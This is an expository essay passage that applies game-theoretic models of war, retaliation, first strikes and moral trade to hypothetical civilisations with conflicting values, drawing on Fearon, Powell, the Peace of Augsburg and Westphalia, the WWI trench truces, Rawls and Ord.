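This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *sm* is greater than *k*.

If the two expect to go on dealing with each other, each can threaten to retaliate. Suppose each leaves the other alone until the other meddles, and after that meddles in every round for ever. A side that breaks the peace gains 4 once and then loses 6 in every later round. Whether that is worth it depends on the *discount factor*, which is how much a side values a result in the next round compared with the same result now. A factor of 0.4 means the next round counts for 40 per cent as much as this one. The threat keeps the peace if the discount factor is at least

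(*sm* − *k*) / (*s*(*v* + *m*)).

This comes to 0.4 when *m* = 10 and 0.8 when *m* = 50. So civilisations that hate each other's practices more have to be more patient to live in peace. The required patience gets closer to 1 as *m* rises but never reaches it, so in this model enough patience can keep the peace at any *m*.

The threat of permanent retaliation makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to meddle anyway, neither gains by stopping, much like the players in Harris's game who stay stuck in a struggle over values. A mistake could also end the peace permanently. If the Keepers mistook a natural illness for the effect of a Mender drug, they would start retaliating and never stop.

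Distance also makes leaving each other alone less stable. If the Keepers needed ten rounds to notice the meddling and respond, the Menders could benefit from it for ten rounds first. With *m* = 10, the discount factor would then have to be at least 0.91.

### When one side cannot retaliate

If the Keepers cannot reach the Menders, the Menders gain 4 in every round without facing retaliation. Patience no longer helps, because a patient Mender gives more weight to future rounds, and meddling brings gains in those too. The Menders will stop only if meddling brings them no net gain, which with these numbers means that *m* is 2 or less.

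A weak ability to retaliate may be no better than none. With *m* = 10, patience can keep the peace only if the Keepers are able to convert more than a fifth of Mender territory. With *m* = 50, they must be able to convert more than two-fifths, because angrier Menders will put up with more retaliation.

The threat of retaliation also fails to deter interference if the first act leaves the victim unable or unwilling to retaliate. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on punishing the other later, because the one who is shot will be dead. Permanently changing someone's values also prevents retaliation. Once the Superhappies had rebuilt the Babyeaters, no Babyeater would have wanted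 revenge.

A powerful civilisation may still hold back because it thinks it has no right to interfere. In the model, such a principle adds an amount *t* to *k*, so that interfering is worthwhile only if *sm* exceeds *k* + *t*. With *m* = 10, a *t* of more than 4 protects even completely helpless neighbours. With *m* = 50, *t* would have to be more than 24. A principle with a finite weight can therefore be outweighed if the stronger side learns something horrifying about its neighbours. A stricter principle, which no objection can outweigh, would still prevent interference, but few of the defenders of tolerance discussed earlier hold one.

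### Why don't they settle?

In the war model, the Menders attack whenever they expect to do better by fighting than by leaving the Keepers alone. The two sides can usually also negotiate. Fearon's main point is that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer to fighting.

Suppose two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the stakes be worth 1, and let side A win a war against side B with probability *p*. If the war would cost the sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

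Fearon measures the harm a war does to each side relative to how much that side cares about winning. If two civilisations have different values and care enormously about how each other's children live, the harm from even a terrible war may seem small to them by comparison. The range of settlements both would accept instead of fighting is then narrow, though it still exists.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling on war, that each side has a true probability of winning, even if they disagree about what it is, and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon then asks what could stop rational leaders from reaching a settlement. He accepts two answers and has doubts about a third.

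### Secrets and bluffs

Both sides may expect to win. If each person in the $100 dispute is certain of victory, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split can satisfy both. In the war model, a Keeper government and a Mender government that each put their own chance of winning at 0.75 would both attack if *m* were 10, although at least one must be wrong.

Rational leaders would know that the other side might have information they lacked, so they would have reason to share what they know. But Fearon argues that each side also has a reason to lie, because a state gets better terms if it seems stronger or more willing to fight than it is. If saying "we will fight for this" were enough to win concessions, every state would say it, so nobody learns anything from hearing it.

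In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, but the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing the plans that made its chances that good.

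A state can make its threats believable by mobilising its army, or by taking some other step that a bluffer would avoid because it might start a war.

It may be even harder to show how much one cares about a moral question. Spies can count the ships in a fleet, but the Menders have no easy way to find out whether the Keepers would really die for the right to feel pain. The Keepers can't tell whether Mender speeches about suffering children mean an invasion is coming or only the indignation without action that the Confessor predicted.

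Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks scholars have relied too heavily on missing information to explain war. In many long civil wars, both sides know each other's strength well after a few years and still keep fighting. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but went to war as it became more confident that it could not accept them. Similarly, civilisations with different values may clear up misunderstandings as they get to know each other, but also discover that their disagreement is worse than either had thought. For example, the humans in the story *Three Worlds Collide* have no quarrel with the Babyeaters until they read the Babyeaters' library.

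### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Fearon's other main explanation is that the sides may find a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. No authority above them can enforce the agreement, so each must judge whether the other will still want to honour it later.

Suppose the Keepers and the Menders have even odds today and *m* is 10 for both, but the Keepers are growing and will soon have a 0.75 chance of winning. At those odds they will gain by attacking. For the Menders, peace is worth 0, a war today is worth −7 and a war after the shift is worth −14.5. If the Menders expect the Keepers to end the peace, and care enough about the future, they will attack now. The Keepers could sincerely promise never to use their new strength, but once they had it they would have a reason to break the promise.

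Fearon adds that a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The Menders might prefer to fight while they have a chance of winning, even if they only expect the Keepers to demand later that some Mender children grow up with pain.

Powell shows that a patient declining side prefers war if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy and Δ is how much the rising side's chance of winning will go up in a single step. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough, but if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. When power shifts slowly, the rising side can make up for each small change with a concession. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked.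 Great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, partly for this reason.

The same problem can make small concessions impossible. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both clearly wanted to avoid. A civilisation that lets a neighbour inspect its schools might also worry that the neighbour will use the inspections to press for more.

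A large advantage from striking first is another reason to distrust a promise of peace. Suppose that in the war model whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.9, and that *m* is 5. Peace is then worth 5 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets −10. If both attack at once, each gets −2. Both sides prefer peace to a simultaneous attack, but each is tempted to strike first. Repetition can't remove that temptation if the first strike is decisive, because the victim can't retaliate later.

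Fearon doubts that the temptation to attack first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme ideas about the advantage of striking first, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons for some time. He thinks it more likely that such advantages reduce the number of settlements both sides would keep, which makes every other problem worse.

Powell points to another cost of peace, the money each side must spend to deter the other. In the war model with even odds, suppose that peace required each side to spend more than 7 in total on defences, and that a war would end this spending for good. Both sides would then do better by fighting, however little they minded each other's practices.

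### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Only one person can be king of Spain at a time, and a dispute over who should take the throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. If no possible result is acceptable to both sides, they may fight even though war harms them both.

Fearon considers indivisible issues the weakest of his three explanations for war, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. Nobody suggested that rival princes take turns on the Spanish throne, but that was because of political custom.

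Powell goes further and argues that the problem with indivisible stakes is trust. War is a kind of lottery, so the two sides could hold the same lottery without fighting. In the war model, suppose *m* is 10 and the Menders have a 0.9 chance of winning. War is worth 5 to them and −19 to the Keepers. If they drew lots with the same odds and the loser peacefully adopted the winner's practice, the Menders would get 7 and the Keepers −17. Both would do better than in a war, but the loser could refuse to change, and the war would begin after all.

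That is correct, but it is hard to imagine a people giving up its way of life because of a coin toss, even if someone could enforce the result. People may refuse to gamble with or trade things they hold sacred. Powell himself cites Hassner, who believes that people often see holy places as impossible to divide, and Goddard, who argues that whether a territory seems divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. A Mender who justifies her claim by saying that every child has a right to a painless life leaves little to divide. She might still accept a settlement that changed the practices, such as one that let the children decide for themselves as adults.

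Bluffing and distrust are nearly always present between states, but states are usually at peace, so we can't use Fearon's explanations to predict when a war will start. He acknowledges this and leaves it to more specific models to identify the circumstances that turn these problems into war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, even with a good theory, we can only identify which pairs of civilisations run a high risk of war.

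### Attacking out of fear

Civilisations that don't care how others live can still attack each other. In a *Hobbesian trap*, each side attacks because it fears that the other will. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) used a computer simulation to test how this might happen between civilisations in space.

The simulation has two civilisations. Each has a level of technology that grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets a civilisation see and strike further. At each step, a randomly chosen civilisation attacks, hides some of its technology or does nothing. An attack on a weaker target within reach always destroys it, and the target loses 1 point and starts again from the beginning.

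Attacking also carries a penalty, which mostly represents conscience. The penalty is 0 for the civilisations that Kuusela and Roy call selfish and 0.1 for those they call weakly universalist, which would rather not destroy anybody but would do so to save themselves. Neither kind has preferences about other civilisations' practices.

Each civilisation makes noisy observations of the other and simulates many possible futures before it acts. At reasoning level 1, it assumes the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes the other is a rational planner that reasons at level 1.

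Kuusela and Roy then put a strong civilisation next to a weaker one that might overtake it, and recorded how often the strong one struck first:

| The strong civilisation | How often it attacks |
|---|---|
| Selfish, reasons at level 2 | Always |
| Reluctant to destroy, thinks the other acts at random | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| Reluctant to destroy, reasons at level 2, knows the other is reluctant too | Never |
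| Reluctant to destroy, reasons at level 2, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is selfish | Up to about 23 per cent of the time |

A civilisation that is reluctant to attack has no reason to do so once it has overtaken its neighbour, because the neighbour can no longer threaten it. A strong civilisation can therefore let a newcomer overtake it if it knows the newcomer is reluctant. If the newcomer might be selfish, the stronger one can't be sure it will be left alone, and it sometimes attacks a newcomer that would never have hurt it.

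The margin of error on the 23 per cent figure is almost 25 percentage points either way, so the figure means little. The pattern across the sixteen combinations of beliefs that Kuusela and Roy tried is more convincing. The strong civilisation attacked at least occasionally in all eight where it thought the other would probably overtake it, and never in the other eight. The weaker civilisation almost never hid when each knew the other was reluctant to destroy, but hid between 30 and 50 per cent of the time when neither could be sure.

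When motives were known, thinking harder about the other side stopped the attacks, although the paper's title attributes them to higher-order reasoning. The attacks returned when motives were uncertain. The claim that selfish civilisations always produce a warlike universe also needs care. In a separate test where attacks were free, they made up about a quarter of all actions, and Kuusela and Roy suggest that the stronger side was attacking on roughly half its turns. That side usually had nothing to gain, so this looks more like indifference than aggression.

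In Kuusela and Roy's model, civilisations know where to find each other but can't communicate. Kuusela and Roy say that real civilisations might manage a simple message such as "I am not a threat". If Fearon is right about bluffing, the message would not help much, because a selfish civilisation would send it too. Attacks in the model also arrive instantly and never leave survivors. Kuusela and Roy mention Janne Korhonen's opposing argument that real attackers would hesitate, because the target might have grown stronger by the time the attack arrived, some of its people might survive and want revenge, or other civilisations might see the attack and decide that the attacker was a dangerous neighbour.

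### Witnesses nobody has seen

The possibility of unseen neighbours has become important in the debate about the "dark forest", an idea from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin in which any civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the idea, finds that the novel's two axioms do not produce this behaviour without further assumptions. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many others, and that something might be stopping them all from attacking each other.

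Dam (2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike first in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. Ten of them, including Kuusela and Roy's simulation, assume that everyone who could affect the outcome is already known. Dam asks how well their answers hold up if an unknown party may be watching.

In Dam's main example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it, which is about as strong a case for striking first as there could be. If nobody else gets involved, then over a first step and two later ones the civilisation can expect to survive to the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might destroy the neighbour anyway, then help a civilisation that had held back or punish one that had struck. Dam proves that striking is sure to be the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes, only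 if it puts the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5 per cent or less. This limit falls to 39.8 per cent with six later steps and 3.9 per cent with two hundred.

Dam shows that the limit is below one half for every course of action, including peaceful ones, unless the civilisation knows that all the alternatives would destroy it, so the result is not a reason to hold back. Striking can even protect the civilisation by accident. If the strike reveals it to a weak predator that attacks at once, a stronger predator becomes slightly less likely to find the civilisation still there, and may therefore prefer another target. In one example with seven steps, the civilisation survives for an average of 4.87 steps if it strikes its neighbour and 1.97 if it does nothing.

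The limits are also worst cases. Above them, some possible belief about the unseen parties would favour a different choice, but a particular civilisation might have good reasons not to hold that belief. The result still weakens any argument for striking first that considers only the two civilisations that have met.

### What a lasting peace takes for granted

Each of the conditions that help to keep the peace depends on something that may not be true:

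| Peace is more likely to last if | This assumes that |
|---|---|
| Neither side has much better than even odds of winning | They agree about the odds, are of similar size, and an attacker that loses also loses its own way of life |
| Each side can retaliate | The victim survives with its values intact, knows who attacked it and can respond soon, and both sides care about the future |
| Power shifts slowly | The rising side can make up for each change before the other decides to fight |
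| Striking first brings little advantage | Nobody secretly develops a weapon that changes this |
| Defence costs less than war | Neither side thinks that one war would end the expense for good |
| Each side knows that the other would rather not attack | It has better evidence than words, which a bluffer could copy |
| The stronger side thinks it has no right to interfere | It will go on thinking so after it grows stronger or learns something worse about its neighbour |

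These conditions can also conflict. Weapons that let a civilisation retaliate may let it strike first as well. The Keepers could prove that they were harmless by opening their bases to Mender inspectors, but the inspections would show the Menders where to attack.

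## Truces between rival faiths and between enemy soldiers

In 1555 the Catholic and Lutheran rulers of the Holy Roman Empire agreed to stop fighting over religion. The Empire covered most of central Europe and contained hundreds of territories, whose rulers shared power with an elected emperor. Each side thought the other's faith endangered people's souls, and they had fought two wars in the previous ten years. In their agreement, the Peace of Augsburg, they promised not to interfere with each other, even though each side cared very much how the other lived.

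### The Peace of Augsburg

The Peace of Augsburg let each ruler choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. In one translation, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* from German History in Documents and Images, the rulers promise not to make war on each other over religion, force each other to abandon their faith, or "induce" each other's subjects to convert. A second translation, in the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, uses "force" instead of "induce", which would still have allowed persuasion.

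Subjects who could not accept their ruler's faith could sell their property and leave with their families once they had paid him what they owed. Otherwise they had to conform. The Oregon translator points out that the Peace did not grant toleration to individuals. It gave religious freedom only to rulers, except in some cities where both faiths already worshipped.

Neither side respected the other's beliefs. The historian Peter Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, explains that Europeans of the time saw toleration as a licence to serve the devil. Yet he counts the 63 years after 1555 as the longest peace in modern German history until the present one passed it in 2008. The Holy Roman Empire saw nothing like the French massacre of 1572, in which Catholics murdered at least 10,000 Protestants.

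### What the rule left out

The Peace covered Catholics and Lutherans and explicitly excluded everybody else. This became a problem in the 1560s, when some German princes adopted Calvinism, another branch of Protestantism. One was the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor. Calvinist rulers claimed to accept the Lutheran statement of faith too, and the other rulers mostly did not challenge this. But the Calvinists' position depended on the other rulers' patience, so they had good reason to want the rules changed.

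The other gap concerned land. Bishops and abbots governed about a seventh of the Empire, and the senior clergy of each territory elected them. If a bishop could choose his territory's faith as other rulers did, he could become a Lutheran and take the land with him. Catholics wanted an exception for church lands, but Lutherans refused. The emperor's brother, who presided over the talks, then used the emperor's authority to add a clause requiring any bishop who left the Catholic Church to give up his office and its income. The clause records that the two sides had not agreed on it.

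Wilson gives two reasons why Protestant princes minded so much. Noble families had long used the church lands to provide for younger sons and unmarried daughters. These lands also carried votes in the Empire's institutions, so if all the lands stayed Catholic, Catholics could permanently outvote Protestants.

In the 1580s the Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so he would have given Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops helped drive him out in a war that lasted five years. Wilson's long peace therefore had at least one serious interruption, although the fighting did not spread across the Empire.

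Letting everyone do as they like at home works badly when what they do there decides who governs everyone. The Catholics could perhaps have tolerated Lutheran worship in Cologne, but not a Lutheran vote for emperor. Two civilisations that shared a court or council might have the same trouble, even if neither cared much about the other's customs.

### How the gaps fed the war

In 1608 Catholic rulers would agree to renew the Peace only if Protestants gave back the church lands they had taken since 1552. The Elector Palatine's delegates and their allies walked out of the imperial diet, the assembly of the Empire's rulers and cities, and the session collapsed. The Elector then founded an alliance called the Protestant Union, and a year later Duke Maximilian of Bavaria founded the Catholic League.

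Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, a later review of books on the subject, Wilson describes Axel Gotthard as the leading defender of the view that Augsburg's failure led to war. Gotthard thinks the Peace used deliberately ambiguous wording to hide a contradiction, because everyone still believed there was only one religious truth. Each side then used the ambiguities against the other until, by 1608, the Empire had split into two camps that could no longer communicate.

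Wilson doubts that the camps were so solid. Most Lutheran rulers stayed out of the Union, and it broke up by 1621 without ever formally fighting the League. When war came, most Lutheran princes tried to stay neutral or even supported the Catholic emperor. In an earlier article, *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48* (2008), Wilson denied that the war was inevitable or that irreconcilable religious hatred caused it.

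The Thirty Years' War started in Bohemia, where the Habsburgs, who also held the imperial title, were regaining strength. Archduke Ferdinand, who was about to inherit the family's Austrian lands, began reserving new appointments at court and in the army for Catholics. In May 1618 some Protestant nobles threw two Habsburg officials and their secretary out of a window in Prague Castle. All three survived. The nobles knew they were a minority and hoped the attack would force the moderate majority to take sides.

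Augsburg's main principle did little to help these nobles, because it let a ruler decide the religion of his own lands. Ferdinand was imposing a faith on his subjects, and a rule against rulers interfering with each other tended to protect him.

The gaps in the Peace helped turn the revolt into a general war. The rebels offered the Bohemian crown to the Elector Palatine, Frederick V, a Calvinist who already wanted more influence in the Empire, and he accepted. Denmark, which had a stake in the German church lands, joined the war in 1625 because it feared the Habsburgs would seize them. In 1629 Ferdinand, by then emperor and winning the war, ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. He used the disputed clause to present Catholic demands as mere enforcement of the Peace of Augsburg.

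At least five million people in the Empire died in the war, about a fifth of the population. The diplomats who ended it wrote that grievances between the two confessions had been its main cause. Wilson thinks the underlying cause was political, since princes and nobles wanted a better place in the Empire's constitution. The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the church lands, because a bishop's religion also decided how he voted.

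### What changed in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, consisted of two treaties. The longer one, between the emperor and Sweden, confirmed the Peace of Augsburg but revised the parts that had failed.

| | Augsburg, 1555 | Westphalia, 1648 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected faiths | Catholic and Lutheran | Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist, but no others |
| Subjects with a different faith | They could emigrate | They kept whatever worship they had in 1624. Others could worship at home |
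| Church lands | Bishops who left the Catholic Church lost theirs | Whichever side held them on 1 January 1624 kept them. Bishops of either side who converted lost theirs |
| Religious disputes in the diet | The majority could outvote the minority | The two sides had to agree |

The reference year was the cleverest of these changes. Protestants had wanted to go back to 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics preferred a later date, but they could settle on 1624 without agreeing about who had been right. Fixing a year also reduced the reward for converting people or seizing land, since nothing gained after it would count.

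The Peace of Westphalia also took away much of a ruler's power over his subjects' religion. Wilson reports that around fifty princes became Catholics in the century after 1648. Under the rules of 1555, each could have made his territory convert with him. Saxony, however, stayed Lutheran when its Elector converted in 1697 to become King of Poland.

The new voting procedure dealt with the fear that Catholics would always have a majority. When a religious question came up, the diet divided into a Catholic body and a Protestant one, which discussed it separately, and nothing passed unless both agreed. Either body could demand this procedure if its members were unanimous, and they eventually did so on questions that had nothing to do with religion. Because the Protestant minority could block decisions this way, it had less reason to fear being outvoted, though the diet must often have found it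 hard to decide anything.

Dissenters gained the least secure protection. The treaty promised that subjects who had no right to worship in 1624 could pray at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith. German History in Documents and Images says the treaty ended rulers' right to make people choose between conforming and leaving, but a later clause in its translation still explains what should happen when a lord orders such a subject to emigrate.

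### Why Westphalia did not ban intervention

Many books on international relations date the modern system of sovereign states, in which no state may interfere inside another, from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. History Today's *Treaties and Turning Points* attributes much of this idea's popularity to a legal scholar named Gross, who called the peace a "majestic portal" from the old world into the new. He was writing for its three-hundredth anniversary, soon after the United Nations was founded. A 2014 post on OUPblog says the treaties do not mention state sovereignty or religious neutrality as principles of international order.

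The historian Patrick Milton goes further, arguing that the peace made intervention in the Empire more likely. In the review *Patrick Milton. Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780*, Close (2024) finds this argument persuasive and explains that it depends mainly on the guarantee clause, in which every signatory promised to defend the whole settlement against anyone who broke it. As signatories, France and Sweden already had a legal reason to intervene whenever a German ruler violated his subjects' religious rights.

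Members of the Empire also intervened in each other's territories to carry out court orders. They sometimes sent troops, but more often they sent a commission that changed how the territory was run. Most of these cases involved very small territories. Two interventions in larger ones, Nassau-Siegen and Mecklenburg-Schwerin, lasted for years. Milton finds that the results were unpredictable and interventions did not always succeed.

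The usual historical model of live and let live therefore included a right to interfere. France could lawfully use the guarantee only to insist on rules that the German rulers had already accepted, not to impose its own values by, for example, making Saxony Catholic. Still, a powerful guarantor can choose which violations to act on. Sweden and France had both justified joining the war as protection against tyrants, and both gained German territory from it.

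### Truces in the trenches

In the First World War, enemy soldiers kept unsigned truces with each other. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed them from diaries, letters and veterans' memories in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). Four years later the political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's findings in *The Evolution of Cooperation* to explain how enemies can cooperate when neither can make a binding promise.

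The truces began in late 1914, when the armies on the Western Front dug in and the same units faced each other for weeks at a time. Both sides ate at about the same hours, and in some places the firing stopped during meals. Soldiers also realised that if they shelled the road that carried the enemy's food, the enemy would shell the road that carried theirs. At Christmas some soldiers left their trenches and met between the lines. Commanders forbade this and threatened courts martial, so later truces were mostly unspoken.

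Soldiers under orders to fight had to find safe ways to show that they meant no harm. Gunners fired at the same spot at the same time every day, so the men opposite knew when to take cover and the generals still heard shooting. Snipers hit one point on a wall again and again, so the men opposite could see that the snipers were good shots and had decided not to kill them.

Limited retaliation kept the truces going. If one side broke the quiet, the other might fire back two or three shells for each one it received and then stop. This worked better than the permanent retaliation in the Keepers and Menders model, where a single mistake could end the peace for good. Apologies also helped. Axelrod retells a story in which a German shell landed during a quiet spell, and a German soldier shouted across that his side was very sorry and blamed the Prussian artillery.

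British commanders eventually broke up many of the truces by ordering raids, in which a small party had to enter the enemy's trench and kill or capture the men there. Soldiers could fake a bombardment by aiming badly, but could not easily fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or bodies. Each raid also made the other side want revenge, even though the raiders might have preferred to stay in their own trench.

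Axelrod treats trench warfare as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which soldiers would have done better by shooting if they had not feared retaliation. That may not have been true of infantrymen, who had to expose themselves to shoot and might have preferred a quiet day anyway. It fits the gunners better, since they were farther back and in less danger. Infantrymen sometimes begged their own gunners not to open fire, because the enemy would shell the front trench in return.

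The British and German soldiers both wanted to survive, and no nosy preference divided them. A British private had no particular wish to change how a German private lived at home. The truces are good evidence about how enemies can signal and enforce restraint, but they cannot show whether people who hate each other's practices would want to. A Mender observing a similar truce might still be troubled by the pain of Keeper children.

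### Why states stopped enforcing belief

*Persecution and Toleration* (2019), a history of religious freedom in Europe by the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, distinguishes two things that people often call toleration. Under *conditional toleration*, a minority depends on the ruler's goodwill, much as in Forst's permission conception. Under *religious freedom*, the state does not enforce belief at all, and people's rights do not depend on their religion. Augsburg and Westphalia are both much closer to conditional toleration, since each named the faiths it allowed.

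Johnson and Koyama explain the change from one to the other mainly by what rulers needed:

1. Early European states were weak. They could not raise much tax or apply the same law to everyone, so they depended on the church to persuade people to obey. In return, rulers enforced the church's doctrine.
2. They governed through what Koyama (2021), in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom*, calls *identity rules*, which treat people differently according to the group they belong to. A king might protect Jews, for example, because they paid him special taxes, and expel them when he expected to gain more that way.
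3. The Reformation upset this bargain. Once subjects belonged to rival churches, the support of one church was worth less to a ruler, and making everyone conform cost more.
4. Rulers also needed more revenue. They built administrations that could tax and judge people without asking about their religion, and so came to depend less on the church.

In this account, according to a review in Reading Religion, economic and bureaucratic growth made freedom possible by changing rulers' incentives. Rulers did not have to become more open-minded first. A critic with three large objections to the argument still praises it in Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church* (2019) for examining how states kept control at home, whereas older theories had explained the growth of states mostly by war.

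A strong state can do without a church, but it can also persecute people more effectively. Louis XIV had one of the most powerful administrations in Europe when he revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were far stronger than his and enforced belief ruthlessly. So a ruler who no longer needs people to share a faith may still want them to. Strength seems to have let states allow religious freedom safely, but it doesn't explain why some of them chose to.

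Johnson and Koyama also write about how states treat their own subjects, so their argument applies to relations between civilisations only indirectly, through a government's reasons for caring about a practice. If the Menders obey their government because it protects them from pain, its leaders have a strong reason to condemn the Keepers, whose contented lives might make people doubt the official view. If the Menders obeyed it because it kept the streets safe, it would have less to lose by leaving the Keepers alone.

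### Whether a modus vivendi becomes a principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls tested whether a peace was only a modus vivendi by asking whether both sides would keep to it if one became much stronger. He thought sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy.

But Rawls also argued that such a peace can turn into something better. People may at first accept liberal rules reluctantly, because the alternative is endless fighting. The rules take some questions off the political agenda, such as whose worship to permit, and everyone gradually learns that the others will keep their word. Most people's religion does not include a complete theory of politics, so they can come to value the rules for their own sake without giving up their faith. If they later notice a conflict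 between the rules and their faith, they may adjust their religious views and keep the rules. Rawls claimed only that this could happen.

The Peace of Augsburg did not grow into principled toleration, although two generations grew up under it. When the Habsburgs recovered their strength, Ferdinand II used it against the Protestants, much as Rawls's test would predict. Part of the reason may be that the Peace's unclear rules taught people to distrust each other. If Gotthard is right, people's beliefs were also less flexible than Rawls's argument needs, because they feared that any concession would endanger their souls. And since most territories had one official faith, few people outside the mixed cities had much practice living with neighbours who worshipped differently.

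The last of these problems would be worse between planets. Rawls was thinking of citizens who vote, trade and go to court together, and who can see that the rules are working. The Keepers and the Menders might keep a border quiet for centuries without their people ever meeting. They would learn that the peace held, but probably not why anyone should value it for its own sake.

Westphalia lasted much longer than Augsburg. Its religious rules remained in force until the beginning of the nineteenth century, and German rulers mostly stopped going to war over each other's faith, but not every ruler tolerated other faiths among his own subjects. In 1731, more than eighty years after the peace, the Catholic Archbishop of Salzburg ordered the Protestants in his territory to leave, and more than 20,000 people lost their homes. The Protestant states protested, and the King in Prussia offered the exiles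 land, but nobody invaded Salzburg.

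## Compromise as a third model

When the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled his Protestant subjects, the Protestant states could in theory have paid him to let them stay. The states had a reason to pay because they cared what happened to people outside their own territories.

Nosy preferences make civilisations worse off when they tolerate practices they dislike, but also give them something to trade. Suppose the Keepers agree to give their children painkillers until the age of twelve, and in return every young Mender will spend a week able to feel pain. Each civilisation loses 2 by changing its own practice and gains 5 from the change in the other's, so both end up 3 better off than if they had left each other alone. If neither had cared how the other lived, each would have lost 2 and gained nothing, so they would have had no reason to make the deal.

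### Trading on moral differences

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade, in *Moral Trade*, as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his simplest example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals and gives little to the poor. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will donate 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles the good she does for animals at a modest price.

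Ord would also call it moral trade if Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat. He keeps the term *pure* moral trade for exchanges that both sides think are morally better, like the one between the Keepers and the Menders.

People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each. The strongly ideological players in Harris's game waste their resources in the same way, because each spends them trying to convert the other and neither succeeds. They could agree to use the resources for something they both value.

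The difficulty is trust, because Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, although she can check now and then and end the deal if he cheats. Ord adds a less familiar problem he calls *counterfactual trust*. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria gains nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Civilisations would find this harder still. The Menders might make concessions in return for a reform that the Keepers were going to make within a generation anyway, and inspecting the Keepers' hospitals wouldn't reveal this.

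Payment can also encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. Someone who sees no harm in eating meat might take it up in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to quit. Ord thinks this could use up much of the gains, but doubts it would make matters worse overall, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good.

### Why moral views differ from tastes

If one person prefers raspberries and another prefers blueberries, their difference is lucky, because they can swap. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that moral disagreement isn't lucky in this way. Victoria gains from her deal with Paul, but she would rather he agreed with her about animals, because then she wouldn't have to pay him.

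Pelc therefore excludes some exchanges that Ord's definition seems to cover. For example, a Jewish worker and a Christian worker may swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Their religions make the swap possible, but neither cares whether the other observes the right day. For Pelc, moral trade requires nosy preferences, meaning that each side cares about the other's conduct.

A moral trade therefore doesn't satisfy the wish that led to it. After signing the treaty on children's pain, the Menders would still prefer a galaxy of Menders. They would have reason to keep trying to persuade the Keepers, who would have reason to wonder what the Menders might do if they became much stronger.

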